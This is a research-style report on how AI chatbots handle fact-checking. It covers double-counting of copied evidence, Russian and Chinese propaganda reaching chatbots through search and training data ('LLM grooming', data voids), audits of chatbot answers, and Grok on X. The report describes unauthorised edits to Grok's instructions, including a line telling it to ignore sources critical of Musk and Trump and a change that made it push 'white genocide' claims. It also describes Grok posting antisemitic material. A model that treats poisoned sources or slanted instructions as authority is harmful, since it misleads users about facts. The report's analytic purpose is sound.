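A report that is twice as likely to appear if a claim is true as if it is false doubles the odds that the claim is true. Two such reports, if independent, multiply the odds by 4. But if the second report copies the first, it was certain to appear once the first did, whether or not the claim was true. It therefore leaves the odds unchanged, and the two reports together only double them.

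The table applies this to a claim that starts with a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4.

| Reports | Probability if all are independent | Probability if the rest copy the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 5 | 89% | 33% |

A checker that mistakes four copies of a report for independent reports would assign the claim a probability of 89% when it should assign 33%. If somebody would have published all five reports whether or not the claim was true, even the first should leave the probability at its initial 20%.

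Real reports are often partly dependent, such as when two journalists interview the same witness but ask different questions. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculate how much three agreeing reports raise the odds that a claim is true when each report is right 65% of the time. The reports multiply the odds by 6.4 if their errors are independent, by 2.9 if the correlation between their errors is 0.3, and by 1.9 if they are copies.

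### Whether models recognise copies

Strong models can do this calculation if they know how the reports are related. When Shao and colleagues described the relationship in the prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed the reports almost exactly right. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three exact copies nearly as much weight as three independent reports.

Fact-checkers rarely have such a description. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that at least 18.9% of 200,000 news articles had a near-copy at another outlet. They then gave four models false claims about invented people, so that the models could judge the claims only from the reports. The table shows how often each model accepted the claims.

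| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note saying so | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| Phi-4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The two smaller models treated copies as confirmation, and the note had little effect on them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more cautious about exact copies but accepted the claim every time it was given three reworded versions. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar problem in medicine, where models give too much weight to several papers about the same trial even when they can recognise the connection.

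Removing copies before the model sees them works better than adding a note. In a simulated news stream, showing models only one report from each group of copies reduced their acceptance of copied falsehoods by 10 to 24 percentage points, and of true claims by at most 4.2 points on average. But the software found copies by comparing their wording, and it missed every article that a language model had rewritten.

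A second method, which compares names, dates and figures, detected 91% of one model's rewrites but only 17% of the cases in which journalists had written different articles from the same source. Neither method can detect when two publishers agree on a falsehood and write about it separately.

### The cost of suspicion

A checker has good reason to ask who chose the evidence. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, feeds about true claims and feeds about rumours promoted their conclusions almost equally strongly, with average scores of 0.889 and 0.900, so a checker could tell almost nothing about whether a claim was true from how convincing its feed seemed. A checker given such a feed should not change its estimate of how likely the claim is to be true, rather than conclude that the claim is false.

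Honest people also choose evidence that supports their case. A campaigner against air pollution will quote the studies that found harm, and a company will publicise its successful trials. A checker that judges evidence only by its purpose would therefore not distinguish an honest campaigner from a dishonest one with the same aim.

Wan and colleagues' defence could easily warn against honest evidence, because its instructions call for a warning whenever evidence implies that the claim is true, and good evidence for a true claim does that too. GPT-5 recognised about 99% of the fabricated evidence as supporting its claim. The researchers treat this as a sign that deceptive intent is detectable, but it shows only that GPT-5 can recognise support. They tested the defence only on false claims, so its effect on honest evidence is unknown.

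Other results suggest that making models wary of repeated evidence could do serious harm. When Metales and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro that three reports were copies, it rejected every claim, true or false, although it had accepted most claims when given a single report. Telling Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to count each source only once made them less accurate when reports shared a source but had independent errors, because they discarded useful evidence.

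False alarms are a bigger problem when few claims are false. Suppose that 10 of every 100 claims are false and that each claim comes with a one-sided feed like those in Hu and colleagues' study. Grounded Monitor would flag about 9 false claims and between 35 and 55 true ones, so roughly 80% to 86% of the claims it flagged would be true.

An alarm would do less harm if it led the checker to search for what the feed had left out, and to answer "not enough evidence" if it found nothing. A true claim whose only source has a stake in it would then stay undecided, which is often the correct verdict. A source's interests can also make its evidence more credible. A company is more believable when it admits a fault in its own product than when it praises the product, but a defence that can only add warnings cannot account for this.

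## State propaganda and chatbot answers

Some governments already publish false evidence on the open web, where any chatbot that searches can find it. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publishes millions of articles a year but has very few readers. In early 2025, an audit found that ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Academics who ran a similar test a few weeks later found a rate of 5%. In another test, in July 2026, chatbots rejected state propaganda about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than search engines. The results vary partly because testers choose different claims, ask about them in different ways and disagree about what counts as a failure.

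### The Pravda network

The network started in April 2022, about two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified it in 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The sites only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, in dozens of languages and under names that suggest a local outlet or a topic such as NATO. These details come from *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), a report by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims.

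In 2024 the network had about 150 domains and published an estimated 3.6 million articles. *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026), another NewsGuard report, counts nearly 300 active sites and 6.3 million articles in 2025, which repeated 115 false claims.

Hardly anyone reads these articles. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, and the network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded that the network was probably aimed at AI models instead of people. It called the tactic "LLM grooming", which means publishing so much material that it ends up in language models' training data or search results. In January 2025, John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow, had told a conference there that by pushing Russian narratives "we can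 actually change worldwide AI".

This evidence about motive is indirect. A contractor paid per article would also publish a lot that nobody reads, and propagandists have reasons to exaggerate their influence.

### NewsGuard's 2025 audit

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, with a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and in the role of a propagandist who wanted help producing misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither.

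One leading question was why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social media platform. He had not, and the app had never been available in Ukraine. Six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact, often citing Pravda articles.

But the audit doesn't show how often the network caused the false answers. Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to the network's false stories, and some of those answers debunked the claim. Even if all 56 had repeated the claim, 95 of the 151 false answers would have had no such link. Two of the chatbots never cite sources, so some of those 95 could still have come from the network. They could also have come from the Russian state media and influencers whose material the network copies.

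### Data voids

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, arguing that chatbots cite Pravda sites mainly in data voids, where there is little else to find. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each question four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Five of the questions came from NewsGuard's report, three were about widely debunked claims, and five closely matched obscure Pravda stories.

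Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and only four of those used a Pravda link as support. In total, 34 answers (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers, while nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot.

All 34 links appeared in answers to NewsGuard's questions or to the questions that matched obscure stories, and none appeared in answers about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if the network had groomed the models, its links would have appeared in answers to every type of question.

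A concentration of links on obscure subjects doesn't separate the two explanations very well. Grooming would also produce it, because flooding the web should work best in data voids. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue says states may attempt grooming by targeting data voids. Alyukov and colleagues accept that this is possible, but think the Pravda network is too indiscriminate to be doing it. However, a network that copies everything will fill some data voids without aiming at them.

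An invented story can also create a data void. Reputable outlets had little reason to write about a ban on Truth Social in Ukraine before the false story spread. An article in Lawfare describes the same pattern in false claims that Zelensky bought luxury properties and a yacht with stolen aid. The stories name particular properties, and as fringe sites repeat the stories, those names become linked to the false claims.

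Attention from reliable sites may make the network easier to find. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia articles and user-written notes on X cited its pages as sources. Marc Faddoul, director of the nonprofit AI Forensics, told Marchl and colleagues that news coverage of the network could push its sites up in search results, since search engines commonly treat links to a page as a sign of its importance. Journalists who expose such sites could avoid this by not linking to them.

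### Pravda articles in training data

The network could also affect models through their training data, as in the controlled poisoning experiments. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) searched for the network's articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 of them in November 2024 and about 40,000 in English a year later. These articles are a tiny share of the archive, whose monthly releases each contain around 2 billion pages, but they concentrate on a few subjects.

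It isn't yet clear whether any model has learned from the network's articles. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, tested whether Llama 3.1 405B could complete a known article when given its opening. The model's training text ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so DFRLab used older propaganda. The model reproduced almost word for word an article by RT, a Russian state broadcaster, about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.

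The same method recovered nothing from Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta's filtering of its training data may have removed them. Common Crawl archived most pages from Glassbridge, a Chinese network, without any text, because the pages load their articles with a script that Common Crawl's software doesn't run.

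A model that has memorised the RT story well enough to complete it may still reject the story's claim when someone asks about it. DFRLab's statement that propaganda has already compromised training data is therefore stronger than its evidence about how models answer.

### Chatbots compared with search engines

People who don't ask a chatbot about a rumour often use a search engine, which can also return propaganda. The US broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to compare chatbots with search engines in July 2026, and published the results in August as *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*.

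NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one leading ("why did this happen?"). They put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude) and four search engines (Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex).

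NPR checked three things in each chatbot's answer:

- whether it began with an accurate yes or no, or challenged the false premise of a leading question
- whether it accurately analysed the premise or the sources at any point
- whether it reached the correct conclusion

An answer counted as a debunk if it met all three conditions, a complete failure if it met none, and "muddled" otherwise. A page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically.

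On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six challenged the premise. NPR reports that the chatbots failed completely less often than the search engines. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), which a language model drafted and Abu-Fadel edited, puts the complete failures at 12 of 180 chatbot answers (6.7%) and 18 of 120 search pages (15%).

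The test was lenient towards search engines, because one accurate link among several false ones was enough to pass, even though a user might not click on it. It was also lenient towards chatbots, because one accurate sentence could turn a complete failure into a muddled answer. Including Yandex may have made the search engine results worse than those of the engines most people in the US use. The 300 results come from only 15 narratives, so a few difficult ones could account for much of the difference.

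Chatbots and search engines cited state-controlled or state-aligned sites at broadly similar rates, so the chatbots' advantage probably came from how they used their sources. For instance, ChatGPT pointed out that the reported number of signatures on a petition against Taiwan's president seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. But state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones.

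### AI summaries above search results

Some search engines now put an AI-written summary above their links. In NPR's test, these summaries debunked most of the false narratives, but they did so less often than chatbots and were more likely than the links to fail completely. Abu-Fadel reports that there were 62 summaries, so at least ten must have failed.

Google's AI Overview appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and debunked most of the narratives. Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half of the questions and usually failed to debunk the claim, though fewer than 15 answers are weak evidence about Bing in general. DuckDuckGo's results were in between.

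A Google spokesperson said the company disagreed with the method because many "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and because such questions are "rare". DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. Rarity matters for estimating how often ordinary searches mislead people, which NPR's test can't measure. But people who have just seen a rumour are the most likely to ask about it, and the test does show what answers they might get.

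Links provide context only if people open them and the pages support the summary, which makes their value harder to assess. NPR cites research from Washington University in St. Louis in which the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. Most of the unsupported claims had no citation, and a small fraction were fabricated. Google replied that its summaries sometimes combine information from several pages.

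### Repeating, refusing and burying the caveat

A chatbot that doesn't debunk a false claim may repeat it, decline to answer, or repeat it and add a warning later. These failures affect readers differently, and audits vary in how they count them.

One question in NPR's test was whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The story came from a video made to look like the magazine's work. The chatbot didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation, so someone who read only the beginning would have seen the false story attributed to a reputable source.

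NPR classed answers like this as muddled, not as debunks or complete failures. NewsGuard counts an answer as misinformation if it repeats a false claim with only a caveat urging caution. Under NewsGuard's rules, some of NPR's muddled answers would count as repetitions, and the failure rate could be anywhere between about 7% and 25%.

Refusals affect trends over time even more. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten AI tools repeated false claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, as chatbots gained web search, answers that neither repeated nor debunked the claim fell from 31% to none. The share of answers that debunked the claim must therefore have risen from 51% to 65%. False and correct answers both became more common because the tools had stopped declining to answer.

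The table compares these audits with one by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and colleagues. For their working paper, *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, they collected 2,268 responses from four leading models about 63 fabricated stories from eight influence operations.

| Audit | Repeated the claim | Neither repeated nor rejected it | Rejected the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
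| NewsGuard, August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| NewsGuard, early 2025, Pravda claims | 34% | 18% | 48% |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| Wack and colleagues | 3% | 16% | 81% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 7% | about 18%, all muddled | about 75% |

The choice of claims also affects the results. NewsGuard tests claims in the month they are spreading, when few corrections exist. NewsGuard says in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that later tests of the same claims give different results partly because chatbots start citing new corrections. This may explain some of the gap between its 2025 audit and the academic one. By the time Alyukov and colleagues reused five of NewsGuard's questions, its report on the claims had been online for more than six weeks.

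The wording of the questions matters too. A third of NewsGuard's 2025 questions were written as if by a propagandist. NewsGuard calls such prompts "a feature, not a bug", because real propagandists use chatbots. That is a good reason to include them, but agreeing to write propaganda is a different failure from misinforming a curious reader. Combining the two into one percentage makes it hard to tell how much risk an ordinary user faces. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions or its scoring scheme. NewsGuard says it gives researchers newer claims and prompts on request.

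Results for a single chatbot can rest on very few answers. When Marchl and colleagues tested the free version of Claude in April 2026, it repeated pro-Kremlin claims in three of 20 answers to neutral and leading questions, citing Russian state-affiliated media each time. They describe this as a sharp increase on earlier audits, in which Claude cited such media in 4% of answers to similar questions. But with only 20 answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Rates can also differ widely between chatbots. In NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, according to Euronews, Claude repeated false claims in 10% of answers and Perplexity in 46%.

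Some audits count citations instead of false answers, which can give higher figures. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, measured how often AI platforms cited propaganda when answering questions about international conflicts. They did so in 57% of responses, according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026). A chatbot may link to a false story in order to reject it, so a citation isn't necessarily a mistake. But the link can still send readers to propaganda, and chatbots rarely warn them about it. Of the 30 answers in which Alyukov and colleagues found a Pravda link that didn't support the false claim, only one explicitly identified the site as a source of disinformation.

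### Questions in Mandarin and Chinese chatbots

A state that controls most of the news in a language can influence chatbots without creating a special network. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 chatbots for NewsGuard on ten pro-China false claims. In response to neutral and leading questions, the chatbots repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. Mistral's chatbot, for example, rejected a false story about a petition to impeach Taiwan's president when asked in English but confirmed it when asked in Mandarin, citing the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

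| Subject of the false claim | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| The West | 15% | 25% |
| Taiwan | 33% | 38% |

The subject mattered more than the language. Lin and Blachez suggest that international media report little local news from Taiwan, and that chatbots therefore find much of their information in Chinese state media. That fits the data-void explanation, although each row is based on only five claims. The audit also included some old models, such as Gemini 2.0 and Grok-2.

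State media can affect models through training too. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, found that models were more favourable to governments when prompted in the languages of countries with less media freedom. In a widely used set of training data, almost a quarter of the content about Chinese political leaders and institutions overlapped substantially with phrasing from state-coordinated media. Waight and colleagues ran their tests in 2023 and 2024, but Messing, a co-author, has since found that newer models complete phrases from state media at substantially higher rates than earlier ones. This is better evidence of propaganda reaching models through training than anything yet available on the Pravda network. Propaganda can reach models this way without anyone intending to influence AI, since the Chinese government had reasons to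 control the news long before chatbots existed.

Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, tested seven Chinese and ten Western chatbots on false pro-China claims. The Chinese chatbots failed to debunk the claims 53% of the time and the Western ones 24%. The main reason for the gap was that the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer questions on subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. Both rates include such refusals as well as repeated falsehoods, so the Western chatbots' 24% isn't comparable with the 24% for English in the Mandarin study, which counted only repeated falsehoods.

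Refusals to answer still help the government that spread the claim, because a state that can make chatbots avoid a subject doesn't need them to repeat its claims about it.

### Whether published fact checks help

If missing information causes many of the errors, publishing accurate pages should reduce them. Wack and colleagues found that models rejected 93% of the fabricated stories that at least one certified fact-checking organisation had debunked, and 76% of the rest. The overall rejection rate was 81%, which implies that fact-checkers had debunked only about three in ten of the stories.

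The gap of 17 percentage points may overstate the effect of fact checks. Fact-checkers tend to choose widely spread claims, which journalists are also more likely to have covered. Some fabrications are also easier for both fact-checkers and models to disprove. However, in an exploratory analysis, Wack and colleagues found that models used the specific vocabulary of published corrections when those corrections were available during the training period. This suggests that the models had learned from the corrections.

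A chatbot that can search the web can use a correction as soon as it appears online. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok about false claims and misleading images before and after publishing its own articles on them. It lists 33 mistakes made before publication and six made after. For example, before publication ChatGPT accepted as real a fake image of a human chain around an Iranian power plant and an AI-generated picture of Earth supposedly from the Artemis II mission, but it made none of the six later mistakes.

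Grok still classified the human chain as real, and two versions of Gemini did the same with the picture of Earth. Gemini 3.1 Pro still gave May 2026 as the date of a march filmed in September 2025. Many of Full Fact's tests involved images and video, and a chatbot may fail to match a picture with an article about it even when the article is easy to find.

The drop from 33 to six is encouraging, but Full Fact's articles may not have caused all of it. Other organisations could have published corrections in the meantime, and answers to the same question can vary. OpenAI and Google also objected that Full Fact had tested their models through an API, the connection that software developers use, which may give different answers from the companies' own apps.

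Other research suggests that good evidence helps models more than extra reasoning does. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes tests in which models working from memory had F1 scores of roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Reasoning added only 0.06, and the researchers identified access to curated evidence as the key to better results.

Chatbots can also find fact checks in languages the user doesn't read. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR about conspiracy theories that had been corrected only in Turkish, and said a chatbot had found and summarised the correction. He also recommends asking the chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again, because the second answer is usually better.

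### What developers do about propaganda

Developers can remove propaganda before training, block it during search, or change how the model answers. Meta told NPR that it filters training data and trains its models for safety. Mistral told Lin and Blachez that it filters disinformation sources out of its training data and blacklists untrustworthy websites. Yet Mistral's chatbot repeated 38% of the pro-China claims across the two languages, almost as many as the worst performer, DeepSeek, which repeated 40%.

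Blocking the Pravda network's websites from a chatbot's search results is a quick remedy, but the network keeps adding domains, and its material remains available from the state media and influencers it copies. Blocking state media too would make it harder for a chatbot to check what a government has said.

Developers can prevent a model from learning propaganda only by filtering it out before training. DFRLab recommends auditing archives such as Common Crawl, especially for smaller developers, who are more likely to rely on public data and less likely to filter it thoroughly. It says that once a model has learned propaganda, the only remedy is to retrain the whole model. That may be too pessimistic, since further training on correct facts repaired much of the damage in the more realistic of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments.

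Companies also fix individual answers after someone reports them. Bing no longer shows an AI summary for the failed questions that NPR shared with Microsoft, and Google said some of its answers had changed. These fixes protect people who ask those questions, but don't show that the systems would handle a new false story better.

Another option is to give the model a correction when a user asks about a known falsehood. NewsGuard sells data for this purpose, so it has a commercial interest in the results of its own test, which used 30 prompts about Russian false claims. Its *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection* reports that leading chatbots repeated the claims 20% of the time, while a system with NewsGuard's safeguards never did. The claims were probably already in NewsGuard's database. If so, the test shows that a model can use a correction it receives, but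 not that the system would recognise a new falsehood.

Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines could warn both their users and the chatbots that rely on their results when a query falls into a data void. Some search engines already show such warnings to people, though inconsistently. A chatbot that received a warning could tell the user it had found few reliable sources, which would be more useful than refusing to answer and safer than repeating whatever the search returned.

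## Grok as a public fact-checker on X

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. On X, Musk's social media platform, anyone can reply to a post with "@grok is this true?" and get a public answer in about a minute. Grok's verdicts agree with a professional fact-checker's about as often as two professionals agree with each other, but it has made serious mistakes about breaking news. xAI can change Grok's answers on a chosen subject by editing a few lines of text. Twice in 2025, edits that the company said it had not approved changed what Grok told users.

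### Who asks, and about what

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) examines fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, two chatbots that X users can tag. The latest version counts 1,555,275 requests in English between February and September 2025, according to *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026). In an earlier version, such requests made up 7.6% of all exchanges with the two bots.

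People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. Supporters of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans. Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones, so Grok's ratings did not simply favor the party that most of its users support.

*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers everything people use the bot for. The researchers used a language model to sort a random sample of 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025 by purpose. The model classed 36.6% as requests for information and 17.8% as attempts to verify something. The rest included debates, jokes and requests for images. The 17.8% is higher than Renault and colleagues' figure, possibly because it covers all languages, and fewer than half of the prompts were in English.

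76.8% of users in the sample tagged Grok only once. The sample probably understates repeat use, since random sampling misses many of a person's other requests.

Grok's median reply time fell from 2.68 minutes in spring 2025 to 59 seconds in early 2026, when Wack and Warren measured it. By October 2026, X was limiting Grok's replies to paying subscribers at busy times.

### What agreement with fact-checkers shows

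In the latest version of Renault and colleagues' study, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok-3's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers matched each other 59.3% of the time. In the earlier version, which used 100 posts, the gap was wider, with agreement rates of 54.5% for Grok and 64.0% for the fact-checkers. Neither sample is large, and even with 188 posts, each percentage could be off by about seven points in either direction.

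The professionals often disagreed with each other too, so the 57.9% doesn't mean that Grok was wrong about the other 42%. Many disagreements may also be mild. In the earlier version, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts both had checked, but one called the post true and the other false in only 13.6% of cases.

Similar agreement rates also don't show that Grok makes the same kinds of mistakes as a professional. Two fact-checkers might differ over whether a misleading statistic makes a post false or half true, while Grok might accept a fabricated video as real, but each case counts as one disagreement. The overall rate can also hide a change on a single subject. If two of the 188 posts were about Musk, an instruction that reversed Grok's verdicts on both would move the agreement rate by only about one percentage point.

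The rates also don't show what evidence Grok gave for its verdicts. Wack and Warren found that 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no evidence. Most people who asked therefore had no easy way to check the answer.

The bot on X may also perform differently from xAI's models elsewhere. In an earlier version of Renault and colleagues' paper, Grok models accessed through xAI's API agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot did, and about as often as fact-checkers agreed with each other, with no significant difference between the two rates. Testing the model alone could therefore overstate how well the public bot performs.

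### Small audiences and few notes

X has a second fact-checking system, Community Notes, in which registered volunteers write short notes about posts and rate each other's notes. X displays a note under a post only if volunteers who have tended to rate notes differently agree that it is helpful.

Grok's answers arrive sooner than notes, but most reach few people. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, the median answer had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. People usually tag Grok inside a thread, where few others will look, whereas a displayed note appears on the post itself. A viral post can attract many separate answers, though, so Grok's verdict on a claim may get far more than 44 views in total.

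Grok and Community Notes mostly cover different posts. Of the 69,157 posts that people had asked Grok about, only 4.9% had received a note of any kind. When the user was trying to verify something, the figure was about 10%, and 2.2% of posts had a note that X displayed.

In 85.7% of cases where X eventually displayed a note, somebody had asked Grok first. The median request for verification came six hours after the post went up, while the median displayed note was rated helpful after 21 hours. Posts that drew more questions to Grok were not significantly more likely to get a displayed note, so contributors were apparently not using those questions to decide what to check, although many questions about a post are a useful sign that it needs checking. Indicator's *Who gets Grokked the most?* describes a public dashboard that tracks the posts people ask Grok about most.

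Some users may tag Grok to avoid an argument. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that people wrote themselves with 50 that went through Grok. Personal attacks followed 72% of the self-written corrections and none of the Grok ones.

The comparison is uneven because the Grok group included people who had only asked whether a claim was true, which is less provocative than calling it false. The study also included only corrections with at least one reply, and Grok's own answer may have counted as that reply. Some posts in the Grok group may therefore have drawn no attacks because hardly anyone saw them.

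### Doubts about true posts

Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026 to see what people doubt. They focused on 29,294 posts that started a thread and were still online. Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of them and judged 51.4% of those true.

This share is based on Grok's verdicts, so it doesn't measure how many posts were actually true. To check the verdicts, Wack and Warren had Perplexity judge 600 of the requests. Excluding claims Perplexity couldn't resolve, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. If Perplexity's judgments were the standard, 50.2% of posts would count as true. The two bots may make some of the same mistakes, since both search the web.

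A checker with 85% accuracy on both true and false claims would be right in about 84% of its warnings if about half of the doubted posts are false, but in only 39% if one claim in ten is false.

Other fact-checking systems rarely confirm that something is true.

| System | Share of verdicts that were "true" or "not misleading" |
|---|---|
| Grok, on the posts people asked about | 51.4% |
| Community Notes written on the same posts | 27.3% |
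| 39 professional fact-checking organisations, 1995 to 2025 | 8.0% |

Professional fact-checkers tend to choose doubtful claims. Wisconsin Watch, which answers questions from readers, is an exception, with 73.7% of its checks rated true.

Contributors on X wrote 2,981 notes saying that questioned posts were not misleading, and X displayed none of them. Wack and Warren traced this to a setting in the published Community Notes software that allows only notes calling a post misleading to be displayed. Raters marked notes that found a post not misleading "helpful" 60.6% of the time, compared with 50.0% for critical notes. X's documentation says the company plans to let such notes earn the "helpful" status, but it had not done so by October 2026.

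Someone who doubts a true post can therefore get public confirmation from Grok but not from a note. Even among the posts that Grok judged false, X displayed a note on only 7.0%. For most questioned posts, Grok's answer is the only verdict that X itself provides, so it matters who controls that answer.

### Mistakes about breaking news

People most want a quick answer during a war or disaster, when there are few reliable reports for a chatbot to find. The Star's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025) reports that users who turned to chatbots for verification during the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in 2025 encountered more falsehoods. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts from the month after that conflict. It reports that Grok's checks were inconsistent and that it had trouble with AI-generated footage.

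In the same war, a false story spread that flight-tracking data showed Chinese cargo planes taking military aid to Iran. NewsGuard found that Grok's and Perplexity's accounts on X both confirmed the story to users, so comparing the two bots' answers would not have exposed the error.

*Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (ASL19, 2026) reports that during the 2026 war with Iran, Grok sometimes failed to identify manipulated material, but at other times answered correctly and cited professional fact-checkers. One of these was Factnameh, the only Persian-language member of the International Fact-Checking Network. Some of Grok's correct answers therefore depended on work that human fact-checkers had already done. ASL19 looked mainly at replies that mentioned Factnameh, so its analysis doesn't measure how often Grok was right overall.

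In Wack and Warren's data, only 5% of answered requests concerned whether a picture or recording was authentic, so an average score would barely reflect failures on war footage. Indicator advises against trusting a single Grok verdict on fast-moving news or conflict images, though it accepts that Grok's assessments may be right more often than wrong across many requests.

### Edits to Grok's instructions in 2025

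In February 2025, X users noticed a new line in Grok 3's instructions telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The line removed one side of the evidence, which can change a verdict without dictating it or changing the model's weights or the web pages.

Euronews describes an archived conversation in which a user asked Grok for the biggest spreader of disinformation on X. Grok replied that it lacked the data to name one, but called Musk "a notable contender". After xAI removed the instruction, Grok's answer was simply "Elon Musk". The instruction seems to have softened Grok's reply without reversing it, though one conversation is weak evidence and the question has no settled answer.

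Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the edit and said that an employee had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He added that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the edit as soon as people pointed it out.

The second episode was much more visible. On 14 May 2025, Grok began telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reports that one reply went to a baseball podcast that wanted a player's statistics. The replies continued for several hours.

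xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. In the company's words, the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI later blamed the same edit for a reply that cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*.

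xAI promised stricter review of edits, constant monitoring and publication of its prompts. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company did not say what had happened to the people responsible. Nobody outside xAI can confirm its account of either episode. When an AI expert asked Grok who had changed its prompt, it named Musk as the "most likely" culprit, according to Dawn (2025), but a chatbot has no special knowledge of who edited its instructions.

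Over the 4 July weekend, xAI openly changed Grok's instructions. It told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, as Czopek (2025) reported for the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. xAI also told it to assume that some information from the media was biased, according to Fortune (2025). Within days Grok was posting antisemitic material and calling itself "MechaHitler". *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) traces some of the edits that followed.

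| Date in July 2025 | Edit to the published instructions |
|---|---|
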